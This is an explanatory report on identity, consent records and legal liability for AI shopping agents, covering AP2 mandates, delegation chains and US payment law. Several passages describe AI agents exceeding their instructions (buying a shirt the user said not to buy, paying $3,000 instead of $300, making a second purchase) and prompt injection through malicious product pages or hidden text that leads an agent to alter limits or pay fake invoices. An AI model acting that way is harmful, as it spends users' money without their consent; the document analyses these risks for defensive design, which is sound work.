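| Face check | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration check | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn of the task | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

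The merchant's side is fast, but the agent needs about 163 seconds to prove a task of only three turns. At the same rate, a shopping trip of 50 turns would take over half an hour to prove and produce a proof of about 13 MB. Lin and colleagues state in an appendix that the proof stays between 150 and 250 KB however long the task is, which contradicts their own measurements. Registering an agent took 507,763 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of the computing work it charges for, or about 24 times as much as a simple transfer. The user pays this only once per agent.

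BAID's security analysis assumes that the cryptography is sound, but allows for an attacker who has stolen keys and controls the computer that runs the agent. Under those conditions the face check looks weak, because the formula shows that two lists of numbers are similar, which doesn't require a living person in front of a camera. An attacker who can read the configuration file could submit the stored template as a new scan, and it would match perfectly.

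The language model is another gap, because it runs on someone else's server. BAID can prove that a reply came from OpenAI, but not that the reply is sensible, and OpenAI could replace the model without changing the agent's registered program. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, try to detect swapped models by comparing an agent's behaviour with its recorded profile. They also treat owners who deny responsibility as a threat, and use signed, time-limited delegations to tie each agent to a human. Such a signature makes it hard for owners to deny that the agent was theirs, but they can still claim that they never told it to make a particular purchase.

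Lin and colleagues intend the agent to check its operator again before sensitive operations. But in the sequence they tested, the face check happened only once, at the start, and the user could have left afterwards.

### When an agent passes on its authority

Agents can also delegate to other agents. Suppose a parent gives an agent $5,000 to book the family holiday, and that agent uses a second agent to find a hotel. The permissions might look like this:

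| | Parent to first agent | First agent to second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Flights and hotel | Hotel only |
| Spending limit | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Expires | Friday | Tonight |
| Further delegation | Once | None |

Saavedra Martinez's design enforces this narrowing along the chain. The second agent can't buy flights because the first agent didn't pass on that permission. It also couldn't rent a car, even if the first agent tried to allow it, because the parent never granted that permission.

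Checking each grant separately isn't enough. The first agent could authorize three hotel agents to spend $2,000 each. Every grant would be within the parent's limit, but together they would allow $6,000. Someone has to keep a running total for the parent, much as Exa counts use per human.

The hotel also cannot identify the parent if the second agent shows only its own grant, which the first agent signed. IETF's *AgentID Protocol* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls this "delegation opacity" and would require every agent identity to be traceable to a verified human or organisation. IETF's *HDP Agentic Delegation* (2026) also covers chains in which a human authorises one agent and it delegates to others. Both are works in progress, and the second was due to expire in September.

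The straightforward remedy is for the second agent to present the whole chain of grants, back to the parent's signature. The hotel then has to check the status of every link, because if the parent cancels the trip at noon, only the first grant shows the cancellation. The second agent's grant still looks valid until that night.

Even a complete chain may not settle who answers for a bad booking. Saavedra Martinez says the delegator and the delegate share accountability, the delegator for signing the grant and the delegate for using it. That makes sense when the delegate is a human assistant, but when it is software, its share must fall on somebody else, and the parent may never have heard of the company that runs the hotel agent.

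### Agents that show no credential

An agent can avoid all of this by using a browser where the customer is already logged in. The shop sees a familiar account and a saved address, and may not notice the agent. This is probably common, since only a fifth of agent orders in late November went through a protocol built for commerce.

A merchant may not see a credential even when the agent has one. Browserbase checks the World ID proof once, when the session starts, and doesn't pass it to the websites the agent visits. Merchants see only a "Verified" browser, which bot-detection companies recognise. If the proof fails, the agent gets an ordinary browser and no error message. Browserbase also offers Verified browsers on its regular plans without a World ID check, so a merchant can't tell from the browser whether a verified human is behind the agent.

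Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over this. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and start purchases. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 precedent that helped Amazon's case, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out another company's service even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. A district court found Amazon's evidence strong and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from the site, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026).

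The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on August 4, 2026. It held that the customer who gives the assistant a task, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's account of an assistant that takes screenshots in the user's own browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its operator's servers.

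The appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. On September 10 it left its ruling in place, MediaPost reports in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 21 Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted.

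The ruling concerns who accesses a website, so it doesn't settle whether an agent must declare itself. For now, merchants in the western states can't count on anti-hacking law to force agents like Comet's to do so. They can still block the agents they detect, but this gives operators a reason to hide their agents. Operators will have little reason to adopt credentials if credentials mainly make their agents easier to block.

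### The privacy cost

Naming the person behind every agent would make mistakes easier to trace, but it would also create a detailed record of what people do. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents?* reports World's argument that well-designed proof of humanity protects people from surveillance. World has an obvious interest in saying so, and its own system starts with an iris scan, but the argument has some merit. If a concert venue wants to sell one ticket per person, an anonymous proof of uniqueness reveals far less than a passport. However, such a proof is nearly useless to someone with a claim for damages, because it doesn't identify the person behind the agent.

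As a compromise, BAID puts an identifier in the public record and aims to keep the person's name private. But the blockchain also lists each agent's name and capabilities under that identifier, and it keeps an agent's history after the agent is removed. Anyone who connects the identifier to a name, perhaps through a delivery address, could see every agent that person has registered. This may not matter for an agent that buys laptops, but it would for one that deals with debt or an illness.

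The issuer could also keep the name and release it only in a dispute. That would preserve most of the accountability, but someone would have to decide which disputes qualify, and the issuer's database would become a target for hackers. This seems excessive when a shop can simply refund a pair of socks, but much more reasonable when a supplier ships goods on credit.

Businesses have less privacy to lose, since their identities are usually public, but the people who act for them can still be exposed. If the architecture firm's agent presents a full chain of credentials, the freelance manager's name could go to every supplier that sells the firm a desk lamp. The firm could instead show suppliers only its own identity and keep a record of the manager's name, which a court could still order it to produce.

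## How does a payment protocol record what the person allowed?

A shop may know whom an agent acts for but not whether that person wanted to buy a particular pair of shoes at a given price. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, tries to solve this problem with mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. The authoriser approves a mandate on a screen, and the shop and the payment companies later check the purchase against it.

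Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026. That version was still current in August, when Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) published *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of it. They found no complete public deployment, so they had to build their own test system.

### Who does what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
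- The **merchant** supplies the cart, sets the price and completes the order.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment on the merchant's side.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which a person reads and approves a mandate.

One company can hold several or all of these roles. For example, a company that sells a shopping agent might also run the trusted surface inside the same app and store the customer's cards.

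The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved, because text on a web page or in a message can hijack an agent's instructions. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent this attack, called prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Every check on a mandate must also run on ordinary code, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

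### Two mandates for one cart

AP2 splits the person's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network check it. The split protects privacy because a card company doesn't need details of the purchase, such as a shoe size.

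A hash links the two mandates. Once the agent has filled a cart, the merchant signs a description of it, *C*, which includes the items and the price. Both mandates then contain the hash *h = H(C)*, where *H* is normally SHA-256. Someone who steals the payment mandate therefore can't use it to pay for a different cart.

A mandate is closed if it fixes one transaction, and open if it only sets limits. When the person is present, they approve closed mandates:

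1. The agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent writes a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that cart and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The person sees the items and the total, and approves.
4. The agent presents the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The agent gives the merchant the checkout mandate and the token. The merchant confirms that the cart is the one it signed, and its processor charges the customer.

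This is similar to ordinary online shopping and to how ChatGPT Wallet works now. AP2's designers note that a traditional checkout can often replace it.

The other mode is for a person who wants to leave the agent to it:

1. The agent writes open mandates that contain the limits and the agent's own public key.
2. The person approves them on the trusted surface and leaves.
3. The agent finds a cart that seems to fit, and the merchant signs it.
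4. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its private key.
5. The merchant and the credential provider each receive the relevant open and closed mandates, and check that the purchase stays within the limits.

As with Maria's grant for the camera, a thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

In both modes, the merchant's side and the payment side return signed receipts. Each receipt records whether the mandate succeeded or failed and contains a hash of the closed mandate, so a receipt for one purchase is hard to pass off as a receipt for another.

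In AP2's first version, a person signed a "cart mandate" for the exact purchase if they were present, or an "intent mandate" if they planned to be absent. A separate payment mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. The intent mandate could include whether the purchase had to be refundable and a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. Version 0.2 relies instead on constraints that software can test. This makes the limits much easier to enforce, but it is a disadvantage if the agent misunderstands what the person wants.

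### Shoes for at most $120

Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy a certain model of running shoe in a women's size 9, for at most $120, within 48 hours. She also wants to be able to return them. The agent writes two open mandates for her to approve:

- The checkout mandate allows one pair from a list of acceptable items, bought from either of two shops.
- The payment mandate allows a payment of up to 12,000 cents to either shop. It also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't spend the money on something else.

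Both expire 172,800 seconds (two days) after she signs. That is long for AP2, whose designers recommend the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. The sample mandates in the documentation last an hour.

The agent first finds the right shoes at $130. The shop's check of the checkout mandate succeeds because the price limit is in the payment mandate. The credential provider then compares the $130 price with the $120 limit, returns an error and releases no payment token. The agent shouldn't be able to bypass the limit by writing $118 in the payment mandate for a $130 cart, because the processor has to confirm that the token matches the cart.

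Next the agent finds a pair for $118, but in size 7 and with no refunds.

| Check | Who runs it | Size 9 at $130 | Size 7 at $118, no refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the signatures and the agent's key valid? | Merchant and credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| Is the mandate less than 48 hours old? | Merchant and credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| Is the shop on the list? | Merchant and credential provider | Pass | Pass |
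| Is the item on the list? | Merchant | Pass | Pass, if its ID covers every size |
| Is the price at most $120? | Credential provider | **Fail** | Pass |
| Can Maria return the shoes? | Nobody | Not checked | Not checked |

Whether AP2's *Checkout Mandate* enforces a shoe size depends on how the shop assigns product IDs. The mandate defines only two constraints, one for the allowed merchants and one for the acceptable items, which it identifies by ID. In one of AP2's samples, the ID refers to a women's 9.0, so a size 7 would fail. In another, the IDs refer to "Red Style" and "Blue Style", with no size given. A size 7 will pass if the shop uses one ID for all sizes of a model, or if the agent lists every size to improve its chances of finding a pair.

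A refund requirement is harder to record, because AP2 has no standard constraint for it. The merchant's signed cart can state a returns policy, so Maria could later prove that the shoes were non-refundable, but she couldn't use the mandate to prove that she had wanted refundable ones.

Developers can define new constraints, but software that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is the safe choice because ignoring unknown limits would defeat their purpose, but it also makes purchases with unusual limits more likely to fail. If the agent adds "must be refundable" and the shop's software doesn't recognise it, Maria either gets no shoes or has to come back and approve the purchase herself. A company that wants its agent to complete more purchases therefore has a reason to leave such constraints out.

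One of AP2's own examples has the same problem. A user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to encode, but "close to the main stage" isn't, unless the agent can list particular seats in advance. The merchant can make the user come back and confirm a request this vague. However, The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that the absent mode is meant for purchases where speed matters, such as items that sell out quickly. The tickets could sell out before the user confirms.

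AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who follows the example and writes 120 to mean $120 has set a limit of $1.20, which blocks the purchase rather than letting the agent overspend.

### The agent drafts what the person signs

The agent turned Maria's request into IDs, shops and limits, and dropped her size and her wish for refunds before she signed anything. AP2 does not cover how an agent translates a request. The trusted surface then shows her what the agent wrote, which may differ from what she asked for.

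This fits badly with the assumption that any agent may be an attacker. A malicious product page could lead the agent to add an unfamiliar shop to the list, or to write $210 instead of $120, and every signature would still be valid. AP2's designers argue that constraints strictly limit the damage even when an agent chooses badly. That works if Maria sets the constraints herself. When the agent proposes them, the protection depends on her noticing that one is wrong, and people may not read such screens closely. Aviv and colleagues likewise conclude that if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand, valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

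Maria could also see one thing and sign another. In a sample request in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the trusted surface one block of text to display, for a $150 rabbit, and a separate block that contains the mandates. The trusted surface must make sure the two agree. This is fairly simple for a closed mandate, where each block has a merchant and a price. An open mandate is harder, because a list of forty item IDs means nothing to most shoppers, and a readable summary might omit the detail that matters.

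The prompt playback in AP2's first version would have helped here. If Maria had signed a sentence that included "women's size 9, returnable", she could have used it in a dispute, even though no shop's software could have enforced it reliably. In version 0.2 the agent must still repeat the task back to her before she approves it, but neither mandate has a standard field for storing that description. Restoring the field alongside the constraints would be easy and seems worth doing.

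### When a company signs for the person

A mandate that "the user signed" might not carry the user's signature. In one of the two arrangements AP2 allows, an issuer such as Maria's bank gives her a user credential in advance, and the trusted surface uses it to sign her mandates. A shop that trusts the bank can then accept her mandates for any agent she chooses.

Alternatively, the shop can keep a list of agent providers it trusts. Maria's provider shows her the mandate in its app, gets her approval, and signs the mandate with its own key. This arrangement is easier to launch because Maria doesn't need a credential. The sample open mandates in AP2's documentation carry an agent provider's key. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, requires the provider to publish at least one signing key.

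With a trusted provider, the shop has only the provider's word that Maria agreed. Usually that will be enough. But if she says she never approved the purchase, the main evidence comes from the provider, whose agent made the purchase and which may owe her money if she is right. AP2 requires the provider to keep the agent away from the signing key and to ensure that nothing is signed except through the trusted surface. A shop can't verify either from the signature, which looks the same whether or not a person saw the screen.

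User credentials are better evidence, although an agent provider may issue those too. In that case, Maria's own credential would still come from a company with a stake in the dispute. A bank with no connection to the agent would be a more convincing issuer.

Neither arrangement necessarily puts Maria's name in the record. In AP2's sample request, the user's credential reveals only the last four digits of a card, the card network and an ID for the credential. Someone who wants to find her must ask the bank that issued the card or, with a trusted provider, rely on whatever is in the provider's account records. AP2 can thus record exactly what the human of record allowed but leave the identification of that human to other systems.

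### Stopping a second purchase

Suppose the agent buys the $118 shoes from one shop and an hour later buys a $115 pair from the other. Each purchase is within Maria's limit, but she wanted only one pair, and the two together cost $233.

AP2 forbids this through a rule for the shopping agent, which must not use an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting its previous attempt. The credential provider, the card network and the processor "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The two shops can't detect the problem because each sees only its own sale. The rule therefore depends mainly on the shopping agent, the one party that AP2's designers have told all the others to distrust.

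This also weakens the promise that constraints limit the damage. If the limit per purchase is *L* and the agent makes *n* purchases before the mandate expires, Maria can lose *nL*, and the mandate doesn't cap *n*. A shorter expiry helps, but software can place many orders in an hour.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests having ordinary code guard the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it. That would stop a hijacked language model from signing twice. It wouldn't help if the agent provider were dishonest or its code were faulty, and an outsider can't easily tell which providers have followed the advice.

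Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, propose moving the check out of the agent. All four work at eBay, and they studied AP2's first version. They were worried about ordinary accidents as well as theft. Agents retry failed requests, run tasks in parallel and write mandates into debugging logs, any of which can lead to someone submitting a valid mandate twice or in the wrong place. Their verifier sits between agents and merchants and handles each request in four steps:

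1. It checks the signature and the age of the mandate.
2. It computes a hash of the circumstances, *SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)*, where ‖ means joining the items together, and compares this with the hash in the mandate. A mandate for one shop therefore fails at another.
3. It looks up the mandate's nonce, a number meant for a single use, in a shared register. If the nonce is already there, it rejects the request. If not, it adds the nonce in the same operation, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed.
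4. It forwards the request to the merchant or processor.

In a simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them without rejecting any legitimate requests. The nonce was needed to catch repeated requests, and the hash to catch redirected ones. The whole process took about 3.7 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second. Two thirds of that time was spent verifying the signature, which any verifier must do.

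The attacks tested were exactly the kinds that the two checks rule out, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The timings may not mean much either, because at the lowest load the three parts took exactly 2.500, 0.200 and 1.000 milliseconds. These figures look more like preset delays in a simulation than measurements of a working system.

Lan and colleagues also tested short-lived mandates. Their register needed about 12 MB for 100,000 requests, or about 120 bytes each, but the experiment lasted ten seconds and the longest period they tried was five minutes. At the same rate, storing every nonce for 48 hours would take around 200 GB, which a payment company could afford.

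The proposal would need changes to protect Maria. In version 0.2 the agent can sign two different closed mandates under one open mandate, and both would pass because each would have its own nonce. To prevent this, the verifier would have to mark the open mandate as used. The hash has a related problem, because Maria allowed two shops and the agent hadn't chosen between them when she signed. The verifier also uses up the nonce before the merchant responds, so if the shop was out of stock, she would probably have to approve the purchase again. AP2's rejection receipts handle an out-of-stock shop better.

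A simpler fix would be to change "MAY" to "MUST" for the credential provider. Maria's mandate can name a single card, so that one provider would see both payment requests. That provider already has to keep running totals when a mandate allows repeated purchases within a budget, so recording that a mandate has been used shouldn't be difficult. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a similar safeguard in a commercial system from their company, ChainIT. The system reserves part of the budget before each payment, then issues a permit that works once, so two simultaneous purchases can't both draw on the same $120.

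None of this helps if the one permitted purchase is the wrong one. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop an agent that someone has tricked into obtaining a valid mandate.

### Accurate records that don't settle the dispute

In August 2026, the AI professor Aashis Luitel argued in Fortune that a dispute over a purchase can remain unresolved even when every company involved keeps accurate records. For example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Nothing connects the charge to the task, so no record shows whether the purchase was within the limits of the request.

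A retailer can accept an order that the user told the agent not to place, because permission to use an account often outlasts the task. The user may have linked the agent to the retailer weeks earlier, and the access token issued then still allows a checkout. The instruction not to buy stays with the agent provider, so the retailer never sees it.

Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place:

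- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits specific to that task
- a way to connect the records of the whole transaction
- a check before each action
- records that reveal later changes

Luitel suggests connecting the records with a random task reference that travels with every request and appears in each company's files. The agent provider would bind it to the limits the user approved, and the retailer would check those limits at checkout. For the shirt, the rule would be "no purchase", so the retailer would refuse the order however much access the agent had. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records, but Luitel points out that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

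AP2 would probably prevent the shirt purchase if both the retailer and the credential provider required mandates, since the user never signed one. But an agent that shops through a logged-in browser can avoid mandates just as it avoids credentials.

Old mandates could also recreate the problem within AP2. Suppose Maria approves a mandate on Monday for a shirt under $30, valid all week, and on Tuesday asks the agent only to compare prices. If the agent buys a shirt within that limit, the purchase fits a valid mandate. AP2's mandates have no standard field for the task, so the record would support the shop. AP2's documentation recommends, but does not require, that agent providers show users their active mandates and the tasks they belong to, and send notifications even when the agent acts alone. This could help Maria notice a forgotten mandate.

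If Maria disputes the size 7 shoes, somebody has to assemble the evidence from records held in different places. Under AP2, they can verify it by recomputing the hash of the cart, then checking that both mandates match it and that each receipt matches its mandate. The credential provider has the payment mandate, which shows $118 going to an approved shop. But the size and the returns policy are in the checkout mandate, which only the merchant or the shopping agent is likely to have, and both have an interest in the outcome. AP2 does not cover how long anyone must keep these records or how a bank would obtain them.

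The evidence may also count against her. UCP's guide describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. A shop could use complete and accurate records to show that Maria had authorised any item on the list for up to $120. That is a fair defence for an honest shop that had no way of knowing her size, but it also means that a person who approves a careless mandate creates strong evidence of their own responsibility.

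### Verifiable Intent and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Two other designs record permission differently. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and OpenAI and Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | The user or a trusted agent provider, and the agent if the user is absent | The user, with a key linked to their identity | The user taps to confirm, and Stripe issues a token |
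| What the approval covers | One cart, or limits on a future cart | Limits, scope and rules for delegation | One cart |
| What a dispute can use | Mandates and receipts | A signed statement that each company can check for itself | Records of the tap, the token and the order |

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, describes AP2 as the layer that defines permission and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The two overlap, since AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. The more useful difference is that Verifiable Intent starts by linking the user to a cryptographic key, often through their device's security features. The bank, the card network and the merchant can then each verify what the user approved without relying on another company's logs. They can also receive different parts of the record, so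 the bank need not see everything the merchant sees.

If it works as Kaushik describes, Verifiable Intent would reduce the problem of a company signing on the user's behalf. It works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it, so other payment systems could adopt it. It wouldn't do much about an agent that drafts the wrong limits. If the agent left the shoe size out of Maria's mandate, it would still be missing after she signed on her own phone.

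*Security and Trust*, an online review of agent payments, describes a version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol in which the user taps to confirm a purchase in ChatGPT and Stripe issues a payment token that works only for that cart. This leaves no open-ended mandate to misread or reuse. The agent can still pick the wrong shoes, but the user can check the size before confirming.

The drawback is that there seems to be no document signed by the user for a bank to examine, so a dispute would rest largely on records kept by OpenAI, Stripe and the merchant. Such records are probably adequate for a single purchase that a person has just confirmed, and online shops have resolved disputes with similar ones for years. They would be much weaker evidence when an agent buys things while its user is asleep, the case that AP2's open mandates and Verifiable Intent are meant to cover.

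### Standards work at the FIDO Alliance

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, the device-based replacement for passwords. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the alliance. According to AP2's documentation, work on a standard will continue in two FIDO groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments. As of August, AP2 was still at version 0.2 and the groups had not replaced it with a finished standard.

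Kaushik wants to prevent companies from developing incompatible ways to represent consent and limits. FIDO has relevant experience because its passkeys already work across many devices and websites. But a passkey only confirms that the right person is logging in. A mandate has to record what that person wants, and agreeing on how to do that will probably be harder than agreeing on signature formats.

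Kaushik also hopes to reuse FIDO's existing certification work. If certification came to cover trusted surfaces, an independent laboratory could test whether an agent provider's app shows people what they are signing and keeps the agent away from the key. A shop would then have a better reason to trust a provider than its presence on a list. Shoppers like Maria, though, might benefit most from standard constraints that every shop's software recognises, such as one for sizes and another for refunds.

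## Who pays in the United States when an agent gets it wrong?

When an agent spends money that its user didn't want to spend, the user can try to recover it from the bank, the shop or the company that runs the agent. American law has separate rules for each claim. Most of these rules long predate shopping agents, and they usually depend on whether the user authorised the payment. A signed mandate doesn't change the rules, but it can help to prove what the user allowed.

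### Personal bank accounts

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978 to protect people who pay electronically from a personal bank account, for example with a debit card or a bank's app. Under Regulation E, which contains the detailed rules, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it "without actual authority to initiate the transfer" and the customer received no benefit from it. The bank must then bear most of the loss.

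The most important part of the definition for agents is that a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it was "furnished the access device to the consumer's account by the consumer". An access device is a card, code or other means of getting into the account, so it can be a password. This exception ends once the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised.

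The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who has permission to make transfers and goes beyond it. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person. Banks therefore have some legal basis for the comparison in Kiplinger's article between an agent and a friend with a borrowed card.

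If a thief steals the access device, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

| When the customer tells the bank | The most they can lose |
| --- | --- |
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No fixed limit on later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented |

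The two-day period starts when the customer learns of the theft, so it doesn't start while a customer is unaware that their password has leaked. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits, and under the commentary even a customer who wrote a PIN on the card keeps the same limits. If the bank and the customer disagree about whether the customer authorised a transfer, the bank has the burden of proof.

### Credit cards

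Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z, which cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But the use is authorised if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority is authority that an outsider could reasonably infer from the cardholder's own conduct, regardless of what the cardholder privately told the person using the card.

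In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held the cardholder responsible for all of it because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. An AI agent that ignores a spending limit looks similar, although a court might rule differently if the limit was in a signed mandate that the merchant could check.

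Credit cards have an advantage over debit cards when a shop sends the wrong item or refuses a refund it owes. The cardholder can often raise the same complaint against the card company and withhold payment, subject to limits on the amount and on where the purchase took place. This protects customers from a shop's mistakes more than from an agent's.

### Business accounts

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for "personal, family, or household purposes", so it doesn't protect the architecture firm. When a business sends a wire or a similar transfer, the transfer falls under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted.

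Under Article 4A, a business can be liable for a payment order that a thief sent. The bank may treat the order as the business's own if both had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can shift the loss back to the bank only by proving that the thief didn't get in through the business's own staff, systems or another source it controlled.

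In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court left a company to bear the loss after thieves used an employee's login to wire away $440,000. The company bore the loss because it had declined the bank's offer of "dual control", in which a second employee has to approve every transfer. A firm that accepts dual control but gives one AI agent both employees' logins would formally follow the procedure but lose most of the protection.

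### Three ways to lose $3,000

Suppose Maria gives an agent the login to her checking account so that it can pay her bills. Consider three things that could go wrong:

1. She asks it to pay a builder a $300 deposit, and it pays the full price of $3,000.
2. A fraudster sends the agent a fake invoice, and it pays the fraudster $3,000.
3. A thief steals her login from the company that runs the agent and takes $3,000.

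The likely results depend on the kind of account:

| | Personal bank account | Personal credit card | Business bank transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | Customer pays. Settled for human helpers, untested for software | Customer probably pays | Business probably pays |
| Fraudster deceives the agent | Disputed | Disputed | Business probably pays |
| Thief steals the login or card details | Bank pays, apart from the customer's limited share. Mostly settled | Card company pays all but $50. Mostly settled | Business pays if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure |

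In the first case, Maria seems likely to lose whichever way a court classifies the agent. Regulation E defines a "person" to include companies but not software. If a court treats the agent's operator as the person who made the payment, Maria gave that person her password and the exception applies. If it treats the agent as her tool, she made the payment herself. In *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Colliander (2026) notes that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer gave access to.

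Maria might do better if she had never shared her password. Suppose the agent had only a token for a single payment of up to $300, and a software fault let $3,000 through. She could argue that she hadn't furnished a means of making the larger payment and that nobody had actual authority to make it. That argument seems reasonable, and if it succeeded, narrow permissions would have legal as well as technical value.

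The second case is the hardest. If a fraudster persuades Maria to send money herself, banks generally treat the transfer as authorised because she initiated it. If the fraudster tricks her into revealing her password and then sends the money, the transfer is unauthorised under the official commentary. When an agent pays a fake invoice because it was fooled, the case resembles the first situation. But if hidden text on a web page takes over the agent completely, Maria could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer and that she never gave the attacker anything. The bank would reply that the order came from an agent using a password she had willingly supplied. Both positions fit the wording of the regulation, which doesn't distinguish a misled agent from a hijacked one.

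Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade publication, describes the same problem from the bank's side. The customer authorised the agent, somebody compromised it, and the bank approved behaviour it couldn't distinguish from legitimate activity. No established framework exists for dividing the loss among the parties. The publication compares this with the disputes over scams on Zelle, the American bank transfer service, where public pressure changed assumptions about what banks owed their customers.

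Maria has the strongest claim in the third case. The thief is someone other than Maria, had no authority, and didn't get the password from her. She did give it to the agent's company, but the exception covers transfers made by that company, not by someone who steals from it. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, she should lose at most $50.

Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections for agents' mistakes as "murky". That is fair when an agent is deceived, but too pessimistic when a login is stolen. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026) is too optimistic for customers in placing the uncertainty with the bank rather than with them, because existing law favours the bank when an agent simply exceeds its instructions.

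The company that runs the agent may also have duties to Maria. Regulation E can apply to a firm that gives consumers its own tool for paying from their bank accounts and has no agreement with the bank. An AI company that does this might have to investigate complaints and refund unauthorised transfers, as a bank does. The rule less clearly covers a company that only stores the customer's existing password.

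### What the customer owes the shop

Even after a bank refund, the shop may still insist that it has a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, already addresses this situation. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts on its own, without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. So contract law doesn't require a human overseer, and Maria can't escape a purchase just by showing that nobody checked it.

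The Act also lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose someone types 40 instead of 4 at an automated checkout that gives them no chance to correct the number. They can cancel if they notify the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and haven't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

The outcome is less clear when the customer's own agent enters the 40. The rule covers an error by an individual who is dealing with another party's program, and Maria made no error at the checkout. She could argue that the agent belongs to the AI company and that her mistake was to give it a vague instruction. This might help against the AI company, but it seems unfair to a shop whose checkout worked properly. A final confirmation screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet would probably defeat the claim, because it would have given her a chance to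 correct the order.

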